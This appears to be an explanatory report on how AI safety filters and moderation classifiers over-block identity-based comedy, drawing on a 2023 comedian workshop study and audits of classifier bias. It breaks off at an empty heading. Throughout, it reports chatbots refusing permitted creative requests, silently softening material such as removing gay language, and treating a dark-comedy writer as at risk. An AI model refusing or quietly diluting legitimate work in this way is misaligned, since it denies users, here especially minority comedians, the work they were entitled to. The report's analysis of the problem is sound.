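# AI Safety Filters and Minority Comedy: Over-Blocking of Identity-Based Humour and the Case for Involving Artists

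## How AI text filters work and why comedy is hard for them

Comedians who write with chatbots have complained that the software won't write jokes about their own minority groups but will write from the majority's point of view. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) quotes one who worked on a comic monologue about Asian women and got back a statement about respect and inclusion. Another asked for a monologue from a white man's perspective and received one.

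These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn how to continue a piece of writing by training on very large collections of text. Those collections contain a good deal of abuse, which the models can reproduce, so companies add safety filters. A safety filter is any part of an AI system that stops, alters or discourages text the system's makers judge harmful. Over-blocking means stopping text that is acceptable by the relevant standard, and under-blocking means letting through text that should have been stopped. The comedians complain of over-blocking and its effect on identity-based humour, which is humour about a social identity such as ethnicity, religion, gender, sexuality or disability, including the speaker's own.

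### Four places where text can stop

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) sorts technical safety measures by whether they act on the training data, the model itself, or its input and output. The paper's examples come from image generators, but the scheme also fits text. Written policies are a fourth kind of measure. They don't block anything themselves, but they guide the people who build and run the technical measures.

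Developers first filter the training data, removing material they do not want the model to learn from or adding material to balance it. A model trained on little sexually explicit material will have trouble producing any. Hao and colleagues point out that filtering data is a slow and expensive way to control a system, because developers who change their minds may have to gather new data and retrain the model. It is also crude, because nobody can read billions of pages. Developers rely instead on word lists and automatic scoring, and a word list discards a page that contains an insult whether the writer is using it against someone or telling a story about it. Users get no message that material was filtered out, but the model is worse at some kinds of writing than it might have been.

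Refusals mostly come from a later stage, when developers train the model on human ratings. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. If raters regularly prefer a polite "no" to a risky joke, the chatbot learns to decline, even when no rater has seen the request. A refusal here means that the chatbot itself does not write what the user asked for. It may decline openly or substitute something milder without explanation, such as a gentle routine for a user who wanted a savage one. Mirowski and colleagues object that this training takes no account of who is writing or for what audience.

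Some of the written policies set rules for users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November for ChatGPT and the company's other products, forbid people to use the services for harassment, threats or hate-based violence, among other things. They contain no rule about jokes on social groups. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, bars the promotion of "discriminatory practices or behaviors" based on protected attributes, including disability. Google's rule is broader. The technology site 9to5Google quotes it as banning "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* allows exceptions on artistic grounds, but a comedian cannot tell from it which jokes would qualify. Google uses both automated systems and human review to look for violations, so the first decision on whether an artistic exception applies may well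 be automated.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the model itself should behave, listed among its goals preventing serious harm and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". A company that guards its reputation has a reason to accept a fair amount of over-blocking, because an offensive joke with its name on it can spread quickly and widely, while a refused joke usually annoys one person.

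OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes several new pages on the subject and summarises their advice as adjusting to the user's history where it is relevant without overgeneralising from it. This guidance is promising for comedians, but it describes intended behaviour, and a model can fall short of it.

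The last place where filtering can happen is the moderation classifier, a separate model that scores text for categories such as hate or sexual content and flags anything above a set threshold. Developers can use one to check users' requests, the chatbot's responses, or both. In the setup Hao and colleagues describe, a request that fails the check never reaches the chatbot, and a response that fails never reaches the user. These classifiers are popular partly because developers can add or change them without modifying the chatbot itself.

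OpenAI offers developers a free classifier of this kind. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on race, gender, religion, disability status and several other attributes. Hostility towards groups not defined by these attributes, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The definition applies equally to majorities and minorities, so it covers hatred of white men as well as hatred of Asian women. If the classifier treats jokes about these two groups differently, the cause must be something other than the definition's wording, most likely its training examples.

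OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists several sources for those examples: real-world data with identifying details removed, labels from expert annotators, and artificial sentences. The company acknowledges that the model may be biased towards some demographic attributes because such bias is common in training data. To reduce the problem, it built sentences from templates in which some subject "is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded". A sentence with a demographic group as its subject served as an example of hate, while one about an object such as a black blanket served as a safe example. The contrast should teach the classifier that a word like "black" is harmless in itself. But many jokes people make about their own group have the same grammar as the hateful example, and the template doesn't indicate who is speaking.

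### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

For each category, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so it doesn't measure how bad the content is. A mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a vicious one written in coded language.

Somebody then has to choose a cut-off. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide to the company's safety software, gives a sample rule under which the chatbot refuses whenever OpenAI's classifier flags a text, with a further check for violence scores above 0.5. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* describes a tool that fails a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest score across 13 categories exceeds a threshold. Under a rule based on the highest score, a joke with nothing hateful in it can still fail because of one violent image.

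A classifier over-blocks when it flags acceptable text, an error called a false positive. Passing text that it should have flagged is a false negative. Suppose a classifier scores ten texts for hate. Five are acceptable jokes, with scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70, and five are hateful, with scores of 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The numbers are invented, but classifiers generally score some acceptable texts higher than some hateful ones.

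| Flag every score above | Acceptable jokes stopped (false positives) | Hateful texts let through (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Lowering the threshold can only increase the number of flagged texts. Some of the added texts will be hateful, which reduces false negatives, and some will be acceptable, which increases false positives. No threshold eliminates both errors in this example because the scores of the two groups overlap, with the highest-scoring joke at 0.70 and the lowest-scoring hateful text at 0.40. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier that separates the groups better. Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistake to make more often, and the two mistakes often harm different people.

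The balance also depends on how common hateful text is. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are hateful, a filter might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag only 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198. It would then block 288 requests, more than two thirds of them harmless.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher one for a particular group. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, therefore calculate the false positive rate group by group. For texts related to group *i* it is

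P(flagged | acceptable, group *i*),

the probability that the classifier flags a text given that the text is acceptable and relates to that group. The measure looks at over-blocking alone, and deliberately so. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a perfect false positive rate and would be useless against abuse.

OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and to avoid blocking text automatically because of them. An application can, for instance, send flagged text to a human reviewer. One product may therefore show a routine that another blocks, even when the score is the same.

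### What comedy adds

Comedy is hard to filter because acceptable and hateful texts often look alike on the page. A comedian who plays a bigot to ridicule bigotry has to speak the bigot's lines. The irony works because the audience can tell from her face, her timing and what she said ten minutes earlier that she means something other than the words. Self-mockery raises a similar problem. "We are hopeless with money" is affectionate when a woman says it about her own family's community, but "They are hopeless with money" may be an insult when a neighbour from outside that community says it, and only the pronoun differs.

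Comedians often draw the moral line between punching up, which is joking at the expense of people with more power than the speaker, and punching down, which is joking at the expense of people with less. Mirowski and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on offensive speech as resistance, link punching up to satire that challenges existing social structures and punching down to the silencing of others. This distinction has two weaknesses as a rule for a filter. Applying it requires knowing the speaker's position as well as the target's, and the script may give neither. People also hold power in more than one respect. A working-class white comedian who mocks a rich businessman from an ethnic minority is punching up by class and down by race, and audiences will disagree about which counts.

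Disparagement humour belittles a person or group, often through a stereotype. Some of it is plain hostility in the form of a joke, and researchers have studied the harm it can do. Mirowski and colleagues exclude comedy used as a weapon against social groups from their argument because they class it as hate speech. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a filter still has to handle such comedy. Its makers want it to separate these attacks from satire, which is hard because the two may share a stereotype and most of their vocabulary.

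The clearest case is reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves for solidarity, pride or irony. Whether such a word is acceptable depends largely on whether the speaker belongs to that group (the in-group) or not (the out-group), but the word is spelled the same in both cases.

A joke's meaning therefore depends on who tells it, to whom and where. Mirowski and colleagues count the speaker, the receiver, the relation between them, the norms around them and the purpose of the communication as parts of this context. The venue also matters, because people who buy a ticket for a late show at a comedy festival have some idea of what to expect, and a content warning at the door can tell them more. Context collapse is the loss of all this information when only the text is available. Researchers used the term about social media before applying it to language models.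 The loss is literal in the Mozilla.ai tool, which is designed to take a single string of characters and, if a developer supplies a list of strings, screens them one at a time.

A writer can restore some of the context by telling the chatbot that she and her audience belong to the group being joked about. Anyone can say the same, however, so a developer who lets such statements unlock rougher material has to accept that some of them will be false.

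### One request, followed through

A deaf comedian might ask a chatbot for a five-minute routine about deafness to perform in sign language at a club night for deaf people. She might want jokes about hearing people who shout at her very slowly and about sleeping through a fire alarm, along with an old insult for deaf people that she and her friends use for one another.

Her first obstacle may date from before the chatbot existed. If the developers discarded web pages that contained insults for disabled people, they probably also discarded forums and show transcripts in which deaf people used those words as she does. Hao and colleagues warn that systematic gaps in training data can erase groups. In her case, the chatbot would write a draft full of the hearing-aid jokes that hearing people tell. Because it didn't refuse her request, she may conclude that it just isn't funny.

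Training on ratings could stop her more visibly. Suppose raters often saw requests for jokes about disabled people, did not know who had sent them, and preferred answers that declined. The chatbot may then decline her request, or write a warm tribute to deaf culture that leaves out the insult and no longer makes fun of hearing people. If she adds that she and her audience are deaf, a model that follows OpenAI's new guidance on context should take that into account.

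The written policies are unlikely to forbid the routine. She is not harassing anyone or promoting discrimination, and if Google's rule on hateful activities did apply to her, its artistic exception might cover her. The risk is in how other people apply the rules. An employee who has to turn "hateful" into instructions for raters, while facing a deadline and worrying about headlines, may well write "no jokes about disabilities" without adding exceptions.

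A moderation classifier can intervene twice. It first scores her request, which contains the insult and mentions a disability. It then scores the draft, which may be flagged in an unexpected category. OpenAI's violence category covers content that depicts death or physical injury, with no exception for slapstick, so the fire alarm bit could raise that score if she gets singed in it. A remark about wanting to die of embarrassment might raise the self-harm score. If the application screens the routine as one string and blocks on the highest score, a single line can block the whole five minutes.

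She would have trouble telling which of these had happened. A flat refusal could come from the chatbot's training or from a classifier, and a bland draft could come from missing data or from an unstated refusal. The obvious remedy is to explain herself and ask again, which may change the chatbot's response, but an output classifier that scores only the draft would not take her explanation into account.

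## What twenty comedians found when they wrote with chatbots

The two monologues come from a study that Piotr Mirowski, Juliette Love, Kory Mathewson and Shakir Mohamed ran in 2023, when they worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They paid twenty professional comedians £300 each to spend three hours writing with chatbots and talking about the experience. Much of the case against the filters rests on what those comedians said, so it matters how the researchers found them and what they asked.

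### Inside the workshops

Ten comedians took part in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten joined one of three smaller workshops online. The researchers wanted people who already used AI in their work, so they approached performers at the festival or in their own network who had advertised their use of AI or joked about it on stage. They did this partly to protect the comedians, because performers can lose some goodwill by working with AI. One participant had friends who no longer spoke to her because of her AI show. Within these limits, the team tried to recruit a group that varied in language, culture, gender, sexuality, nationality and race.

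Mirowski and Mathewson are also performers who have used AI on stage since 2016, first as a duo called HumanMachine and later with an improvised theatre company, Improbotics. The participants knew this and knew who employed the organisers. Some asked whether the organisers were on the AI's side or the comedians'.

After a short survey about their background, the comedians wrote alone with a chatbot for about 45 minutes. The researchers asked them to aim for material they would be comfortable presenting, though it didn't have to be finished. The comedians could ask for jokes, develop one over several requests, or give the chatbot some of their old material to analyse or rewrite. In Edinburgh everyone used ChatGPT-3.5 through a plain text page the researchers supplied. The online participants used their own accounts with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 or Google's Bard. Most of the languages they wrote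 in were European, but some comedians used Hindi or Tamil.

The comedians then filled in three more surveys and talked in a group for an hour. The researchers worked through the transcripts sentence by sentence, labelled each comment by subject, and sorted the labels into themes that came up across the four groups.

### A mediocre score

One of the surveys produced a Creativity Support Index, a score out of 100 for how well a tool supports creative work. It covers six dimensions: exploring ideas, expressing oneself, immersion, enjoyment, results that repay the effort, and collaboration. Participants rate two statements about each dimension from 1 to 10. They then see the dimensions in pairs, fifteen pairs in all, and choose the one in each pair that matters more to them. The standard formula is

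CSI = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆) / 3,

where *s* is the sum of a participant's two ratings for a dimension and *w* is the number of times she chose that dimension. Top ratings throughout give 15 × 20 / 3 = 100. The weights are useful here because the collaboration statements are about working with other people, and these comedians wrote alone. Anyone who never chose collaboration gave it a weight of zero.

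Mirowski and colleagues' twenty comedians gave the chatbots an average score of 54.6, on a scale where the researchers describe 90 as excellent and 50 as mediocre. The standard deviation was 18.1, so if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of the comedians fell below 36 or above 73. Opinions in the discussions also varied widely. One comedian thought AI was very bad at comedy and added, "I don't want to live in a world where it gets better". Another liked the details the chatbot came up with and thought they might turn into something.

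The average was 50 in August (standard deviation 15.8) and 60 in December (19.6), a difference the authors did not consider significant. With ten people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 27. Even a real rise would be hard to interpret, because the December participants were different people, working at home, with a choice of chatbots.

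Full-time stand-ups gave lower scores than improvisers, actors and dancers, and comedians who had already performed AI-written material gave higher ones. People who wrote in languages other than English also gave higher scores, even though several participants complained that the chatbots were too Western. These subgroups come from a group of only twenty, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from any of the differences.

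The index also can't distinguish bad writing from blocked writing, because none of its questions is about refusals. A comedian who received five dull monologues could have given the same score as one who received five refusals. The evidence about filtering comes from the discussions.

### What the filters stopped

Some of the comedians objected to the timing of the filtering more than to any particular block. One explained that a writer goes through stages, one of which is noticing that a draft is offensive or marginalises people, and that the chatbot starts doing this "before you have a chance to explore". Another said that writers moderate themselves anyway by not using the bad material. This is a convincing account of how people write comedy, and it applies to comedians of every background. A first draft harms nobody while it stays in a notebook, but the company that runs the chatbot can't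 tell whether the user will throw the draft away or post it.

Other complaints were about subject matter. Four comedians had trouble getting sexually suggestive material and three had trouble with offensive jokes. One who writes dark comedy said the chatbot responded as if he might be suicidal and "just stopped giving me anything". The developers are hard to blame for that last case, because the same words could come from somebody in danger, who might lose much more than an afternoon's work. These blocks also do not single out minorities, since a comedian from any group who writes about sex or death can run into them.

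Other complaints were about identity. One comedian said the chatbot was "taking out the gay language" to make the material more palatable, which was especially galling because the show was about who decides what counts as politically correct. The chatbot had refused by substituting something milder, and a writer less sure of her own voice might have taken this for helpful editing. The comedian with the monologue about Asian women got an open refusal.

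Another comedian could not get the chatbot to work with the terms "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and resented "having to use the language of the oppressor" to get round the problem. The comedian suspected that people of colour would meet this obstacle more often, because they have more reason to write about such things. This is plausible even if the filter treats every user identically, since a rule against mentioning white supremacy only affects comedians who want to mention it.

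The contrast between the monologues is the study's most quotable finding, but it is an anecdote from two people. The first reported that the chatbot had refused her, though her wording ("I wrote a comedic monologue") leaves it unclear whether she had asked it for a monologue or shown it one of her own. The second remarked that the chatbot was uncomfortable with a monologue about an Asian woman but had just written one from a white man's point of view.

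Those requests differ in more than race and gender. A monologue *about* an Asian woman makes her the subject of the jokes, while one *from the perspective of* a white man makes him the person telling them. A chatbot that tended to refuse jokes about any group but would write in anybody's voice would have produced the same results. Chatbots' answers also vary at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when repeated. A controlled test would change only the identity named in the request and repeat each version many times.

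Mirowski and colleagues label their quotations by participant, and thirteen of the twenty comedians are quoted criticising filtering. Only four of them describe it as suppressing a minority perspective or a subject that matters to minorities. The paper reports that "many participants" were frustrated when the chatbot rejected prompts written from their own identity, but it quotes three people on the point, though more may have agreed.

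### Dull jokes with nothing blocked

Six participants called the chatbots' writing bland or generic. One compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Others complained that the chatbots adapted only superficially to different cultures. When a comedian switched the whole conversation to Indian languages, the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Another set a scene in Sweden and got names that were not typically Swedish.

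The chatbots probably fell back on what was common in the large amount of American and British writing they had learned from, since no safety rule forbids Swedish names. Some of the comedians also blamed the training data. One said it held too few black voices to produce an accurate one, and another found few references to Indian authors, though a colleague doubted that AI should be copying black comedians at all.

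Other cases are harder to classify. A harmless monologue about a gay wedding may be a hidden refusal or the best the chatbot could do. One way to find out is to ask for jokes about an uncontroversial subject, such as parking. If those are just as weak, caution about identity is probably not the main problem. The comedians didn't run this test formally, but their comments about jokes in general suggest that the parking jokes would have been weak too. One usually had to supply the punchline himself, and another said that the only funny thing in the finished text was the joke she had put in the prompt.

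The comedians found the chatbots useful for translation, criticism, historical detail and, above all, quick first drafts. One called the result "a vomit draft" that he would have to keep improving. Several thought chatbots would never write better jokes, because they have no life experience to draw on and no knowledge of the audience. A comedian who works in both India and the UK said the two audiences need different material. Another complained that the chatbot couldn't punch up or down and so couldn't take risks.

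All this limits what a looser filter could have achieved in 2023. The comedian writing about Asian women would have received a monologue, though probably a poor one. The white man's monologue may well have been poor too, since we know only that the chatbot wrote it. Even so, a bad draft would have given the comedian something to work on, unlike a statement about inclusion.

### How far to trust the testimony

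Before the study, the researchers predicted that participants would make these complaints about stereotypes, censorship, missing context and blandness. They then asked about all four. One question was "Should the output of AI tools be allowed to be edgy?", and few comedians will say no to that in front of their peers. The researchers acknowledge that their questions were leading. The group setting may have added to the effect, since one person's story about a refusal tends to remind others of their own.

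However, leading questions are more likely to sway people's opinions than to make them invent incidents. Someone who has never thought about moderation can be persuaded to dislike it in an hour, but is unlikely to make up a chatbot's exact words about respect and inclusion. The comedians' accounts of particular refusals are therefore more believable than their general verdicts on censorship.

Recruitment may also have skewed the results. Mirowski and colleagues think that choosing comedians who already used AI probably made the scores more favourable. Its effect on the findings about filtering is less clear. Experienced users may know how to word a request so that it gets through, or they may try more daring requests and meet more refusals.

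The most serious gap is that the researchers collected no demographic data, in order to keep participants anonymous. The central complaint is that filters get in the way of minority comedians more than others. Checking this would require knowing who belonged to which group, how many requests each person made and how many of those failed, but the study reports none of this. It also doesn't match the complaints to particular chatbots, so a reader can't tell whether ChatGPT-4 refused less than ChatGPT-3.5.

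Google DeepMind staff published the paper, and their employer made one of the chatbots tested. This would be more worrying if the findings had been flattering, but the comedians in the paper accuse products like Google's of censorship.

### Comedians and AI since 2023

*The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson, 2025), which shares two authors with the comedian study, argues that researchers should judge AI comedy in front of live audiences. Paid online raters, the usual alternative, may not care much about the task and lack the context of a show. In Improbotics performances, some actors, known as Cyborgs, speak lines that a language model writes during the scene. In earlier shows, a second performer picked the most promising line from a continuous stream and sent it to the Cyborg's earpiece. At the 2024 Fringe, the company replaced the earpieces with augmented-reality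 glasses so that the Cyborg could read the suggestions and choose one while trying to keep eye contact with the other actors.

In *Why a DeepMind AI researcher thinks there's a connection* (Confino, 2025), Mirowski calls the person who chooses from the model's output "a curator, a human in the loop". This is close to the role the workshop participants wanted when they said that writers moderate themselves. The model produces plenty of material and the performer discards most of it, but the performer cannot choose lines that the model refuses to generate.

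Improvisers may mind that less than stand-ups do. Much of the comedy in the early robot shows came from a human actor trying to justify whatever the machine had just said, and a good improviser could probably get a laugh out of a sudden statement on respect and inclusion. That might be one reason improvisers in the workshops scored the chatbots higher. Live shows are also a doubtful test of the model, because the audience may be laughing at how the actor rescues a line or enjoying the novelty of the premise. When Improbotics asked audiences to guess which actors were getting their lines from an AI, the other actors learned to "sound like an AI" to confuse the audience.

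More recently, comedians discussing chatbots have complained mainly that they are boring. In Canadian Press' *Can AI ever be funny?* (2025), the comedian Jon Lajoie recalls asking ChatGPT for help with a bizarre film idea and getting something "super boring" about dentures and a talking raccoon. King Willonius, who makes AI song and video parodies, refines his own notes with a chatbot but wouldn't simply ask it for a joke. The comedy scholar Michelle Robinson suggests that most good jokes are a little dangerous, and that chatbots can't adjust how provocative a joke is to suit the moment. Cautious training could be part of the reason, though Robinson doesn't claim to know what is missing.

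Short (2026), who teaches stand-up, makes a similar complaint in *Can AI have a role in writing comedy?* He thinks AI pushes writers "towards the average", and he once guessed that a performer had used it because the set was well constructed but strangely hollow. ChatGPT supposedly wrote his own Fringe show that summer, but he improvised the routines himself. According to Chortle's review, *Tom Short* (2026), the audience proposed subjects including the Titanic and adult circumcision, and the software offered tips such as "present confidently".

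Nobody in these accounts mentions a refusal, which is mildly encouraging but isn't good evidence that the problem has gone away. None of these comedians describes trying to write about a minority identity. Lajoie used AI tools to animate Jesus as a podcast host interviewing the Easter Bunny, but a joke about the majority religion reveals little about how chatbots handle jokes about minorities. Comedians who kept meeting refusals may also have given up on chatbots, and so would be unlikely to appear in articles about comedians who use AI. Without a repeat of the 2023 exercise on current models, we don't know whether a chatbot would now write the monologue about Asian women.

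The jokes have improved more clearly, at least for one performer. Millerick (2026), in *Could AI replace me?*, describes commissioning an AI version of himself from a company run by a friend, who fed it fifteen years of his stand-up. He calls the result "terrifyingly good". He was promoting a show, but the critic Richardson (2026), in *Garrett Millerick*, also found the AI funny, and better than many of the human acts at the Fringe. It improvised on suggestions from the audience, and Millerick beat it only narrowly. Many of the workshop participants had believed that AI would never reach a human standard in comedy, and a good review at the Fringe makes that belief harder to defend.

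Training a model on a comedian's jokes does not always make it less bland, however. *HumorGen* (2026) further trained a small joke-writing model on 998 jokes by the professional comedian Shaun Eli, and the model's rating fell from 1083.9 to 653.1. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between jokes written for performance and jokes written for reading. In one sample, given a headline about Panamanian lawmakers visiting Taiwan, the model wrote a joke involving stir-fried rice, kung fu and chopsticks. It did not refuse, but it relied on stock stereotypes that would have been of little use to a comedian who wanted to write about her own Chinese family.

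Some researchers now consult comedians when they design such systems. For *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a team interviewed five people who performed comedy or knew it well, including three stand-ups. The team used their advice to build an AI act that jokes about being a machine. The interviews dealt with performance technique, so they add little on filtering.

*OpenMic* (2026) describes a system for writing Chinese stand-up that bears more directly on the workshop complaints. Before the system drafts any jokes, one component profiles the audience and lists things to avoid, including sensitive references and very offensive wording. The Edinburgh and online participants disliked this kind of early editing, but the system also takes account of the audience, which they said chatbots failed to do. Whether the deaf comedian could use her old insult with a deaf audience would depend on the list.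 The system might allow the word if the profile recorded who would be in the room, but would exclude it if the list included every insult for disabled people by default.

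## Moderation classifiers that treat identity words as signs of harm

A moderation classifier learns from examples which words tend to appear in abuse, and those words can include the ordinary names of the targeted groups. Unlike a system that uses a list of banned insults, a classifier has no list that someone can read and remove a word from when a joke is blocked.

### How a group's name comes to predict abuse

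Developers train a moderation classifier on thousands of texts that human raters have marked as hateful or acceptable. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores match the raters' marks as closely as possible. If a word appears more often in the hateful texts than in the acceptable ones, the classifier learns to raise the score of any text that contains it, even if the word itself is polite.

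Suppose there are 500 hateful texts and 500 acceptable ones, and "gay" appears in 40 of the hateful texts and 10 of the acceptable ones. Four out of five texts containing the word are then hateful. A classifier that looked at nothing else would give a score of 0.8 to any sentence with "gay" in it, including "My gay uncle fixed the boiler". The other words can bring the score down. If "uncle" is half as common in hateful texts as in acceptable ones, and the remaining words are equally common in both, a very simple classifier would multiply the odds:

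4 × ½ = 2.

The odds are two to one in favour of hate, a score of about 0.67. Mentioning the uncle lowered the score, but a threshold of 0.5 would still block the joke.

Modern classifiers score words in combination and do much better, but an identity word still raises the score. This matters most when the rest of the text does little to offset it, as in a one-liner.

Real datasets can be more lopsided than the invented example. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined sentences containing neutral words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "woman" in HateXplain, a public dataset of posts with hate-speech labels. Raters had marked 85 per cent of these sentences as hate speech. The share was 97 per cent for words referring to Muslims, 89 per cent for Jewish people, 76 per cent for LGBTQIA+ people and 71 per cent for women. A classifier trained only on HateXplain would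 have very few examples of Muslims being mentioned without abuse. Most companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders have to infer the problem from the scores their classifiers produce.

### Changing only the group

One way to test whether a classifier treats identity words as signs of harm is to change only the group named in a sentence. Hartmann and colleagues tried this on five commercial services: those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Perspective API, a free classifier from Jigsaw, which Google's parent company owns. "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36. The LGBTQIA+ version scored 0.31 and the straight version 0.25. However, "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, slightly more than the same sentence about black people (0.31) and much more than the one about Asian people (0.21).

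The full test used about 35,000 pairs of sentences. Words for LGBTQIA+ people scored higher than their majority counterparts on every service. "Gay" added the most, 0.24 on average, easily enough to push a borderline joke over a threshold. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than the corresponding words for white people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of abuse against Latino and Asian people, which would make the low scores a sign of poor protection. OpenAI's classifier showed the least bias overall.

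More recent evidence suggests that a group's name is seldom enough by itself to produce a high hate score. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven moderation systems on template sentences that say something positive about each of 125 groups. When the sentences contained no slurs, five of the systems gave average hate scores below 0.02, while Perspective and a classifier from Mistral averaged around 0.1. Comedians' material is rarely this positive and tends to include complaints, exaggeration and swearing, any of which can combine with the identity word to raise the score.

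### Comparing groups by their false positives

Real texts are messier than templates, so an audit of them needs a way to separate a service that is strict with everyone from one that is stricter with some groups. Proebsting and colleagues divide a group's false positive rate by the rate for all the acceptable texts in the dataset, and call the result speech suppression:

speech suppression for group *i* = P(flagged | acceptable, group *i*) / P(flagged | acceptable).

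Say a classifier wrongly flags 100 out of 2,000 acceptable texts, or 5 per cent. If 200 of those texts are about Muslims and it flags 30 of them, the rate for that group is 15 per cent and the group's speech suppression value is 15 / 5 = 3. A value of 1 means that the group's texts are wrongly flagged at the same rate as the dataset as a whole. The ratio does not show how often texts are wrongly flagged, since 0.3 per cent against 0.1 per cent also gives 3. For services that return scores without a verdict, the researchers compare median scores instead.

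The researchers tested Perspective, Google's text moderation, OpenAI's classifier and two language models that score text according to written instructions. The language models were Anthropic's Claude and Llama Guard, a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training for moderation. Four of the seven datasets together contain about 544,000 mostly short texts, such as tweets and online comments. The other three contain about 24,000 longer texts, which the paper calls generative AI data. That name is a little misleading, because most of them are summaries of films and television episodes from Wikipedia and film databases, used as stand-ins for the stories that people might ask a chatbot to write. The researchers counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13, TV-14 or milder.

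The researchers then sorted the texts into nine overlapping groups, using word lists, human labels and film categories. The table gives the worst-affected group for each service.

| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
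| Claude | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

Because a single text can belong to several groups, Proebsting and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each group label while holding the other labels and the text's length and type constant. Every service was harsher on text about non-Christian religions, and at OpenAI the label roughly tripled the odds of a wrongful flag. Most of the services were also harsher on text about men, women and white people than on text with no identity label. The estimated effect of the "white" label was larger than that of the "non-white" label on all five services, although the gap at Google was tiny.

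The paper names straight and Christian text as the exceptions. The results mostly support the exception for straight text, since only Perspective gave it higher scores than otherwise similar text. The support is weaker for Christian text. Claude and Llama Guard flagged it less often than other text, but OpenAI's classifier flagged it more often, and Google gave it considerably higher scores. Disability doesn't fit the expected pattern either, because OpenAI and Llama Guard were slightly less likely to flag text about it.

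These results don't show that classifiers simply favour the majority. The "white" result may be because people seldom describe anyone as white unless they are arguing about race. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of OpenAI's false positives from the short texts and found that 42 were political. A white comedian's routine about his divorce probably wouldn't mention that he is white, so a study like this one would not count it as text about white people. The audit compares texts that name different identities, so it can't show how classifiers treat comedians who never need to name theirs.

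The services also made far fewer mistakes on the longer texts. OpenAI's false positive rate was 20 per cent on the short texts and 3 per cent on the longer ones, and Llama Guard's fell from 20 to 6 per cent. (The paper gives 60 per cent for Claude on short texts, which is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 1.97 for white people, since together they would mean flagging 118 per cent of their acceptable texts.) The researchers think the summaries were easier because Wikipedia editors don't write like people quarrelling online. Length doesn't explain the difference, because other things being equal, every service except Llama Guard was more likely to flag longer texts. A stand-up set may be as long as a plot summary, but its tone is much closer to that of an online quarrel.

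A model with a low average false-positive rate can also have a high rate for particular groups. Claude flagged about a quarter of the acceptable longer texts about men. Violence was the most common theme among these false positives, so action films may explain the high rate. Proebsting and colleagues warn that they can't fully separate the effect of a group from the effect of the plots it appears in.

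One of their short-text datasets does allow that separation, because it inserts different identity words into the same phrases. It also tests OpenAI's remedy of training on template sentences. OpenAI's classifier flagged almost none of the acceptable phrases about seven of the nine groups, but it flagged acceptable phrases with LGBT words at 3.6 times the overall rate and those with words for straight people at 1.8 times. So the remedy worked for religion, race, gender and disability, at least on phrases much like the training data, but failed for sexual orientation.

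### Flags for the wrong kind of harm

The categories of the flags may explain that failure. Proebsting and colleagues found that the services tended to flag both LGBT and straight text as sexual. The template sentences OpenAI has described dealt with hate, and their subjects were selfish or foolish. These sentences may have taught the classifier that the word "gay" is not hateful without teaching it that a gay wedding is not sexual.

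Mentions of other groups trigger different categories. Text about disability was more likely than other text to be flagged for self-harm, and Google's service also marked it as health-related. Classifiers learn such links from words that often appear together. Writing about disability and writing about self-harm both often deal with illness, pain or depression, so a classifier may raise the self-harm score for a joke about a broken stairlift. Non-Christian text was more likely to be flagged as hateful because, as HateXplain shows, a large share of the sentences that mention Muslims or Jews in such datasets are attacks on them. The classifier learns to associate these words with hatred and can then mistake a Muslim's joke about fasting for an attack on Muslims.

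The category of a flag affects both what the user sees and how a developer can fix the error. If an application responds to self-harm flags with a helpline number, a disabled comedian who asked for a punchline gets that number instead. Even raising the hate threshold to its maximum would not help, because the text was flagged for self-harm.

### Error rates by group

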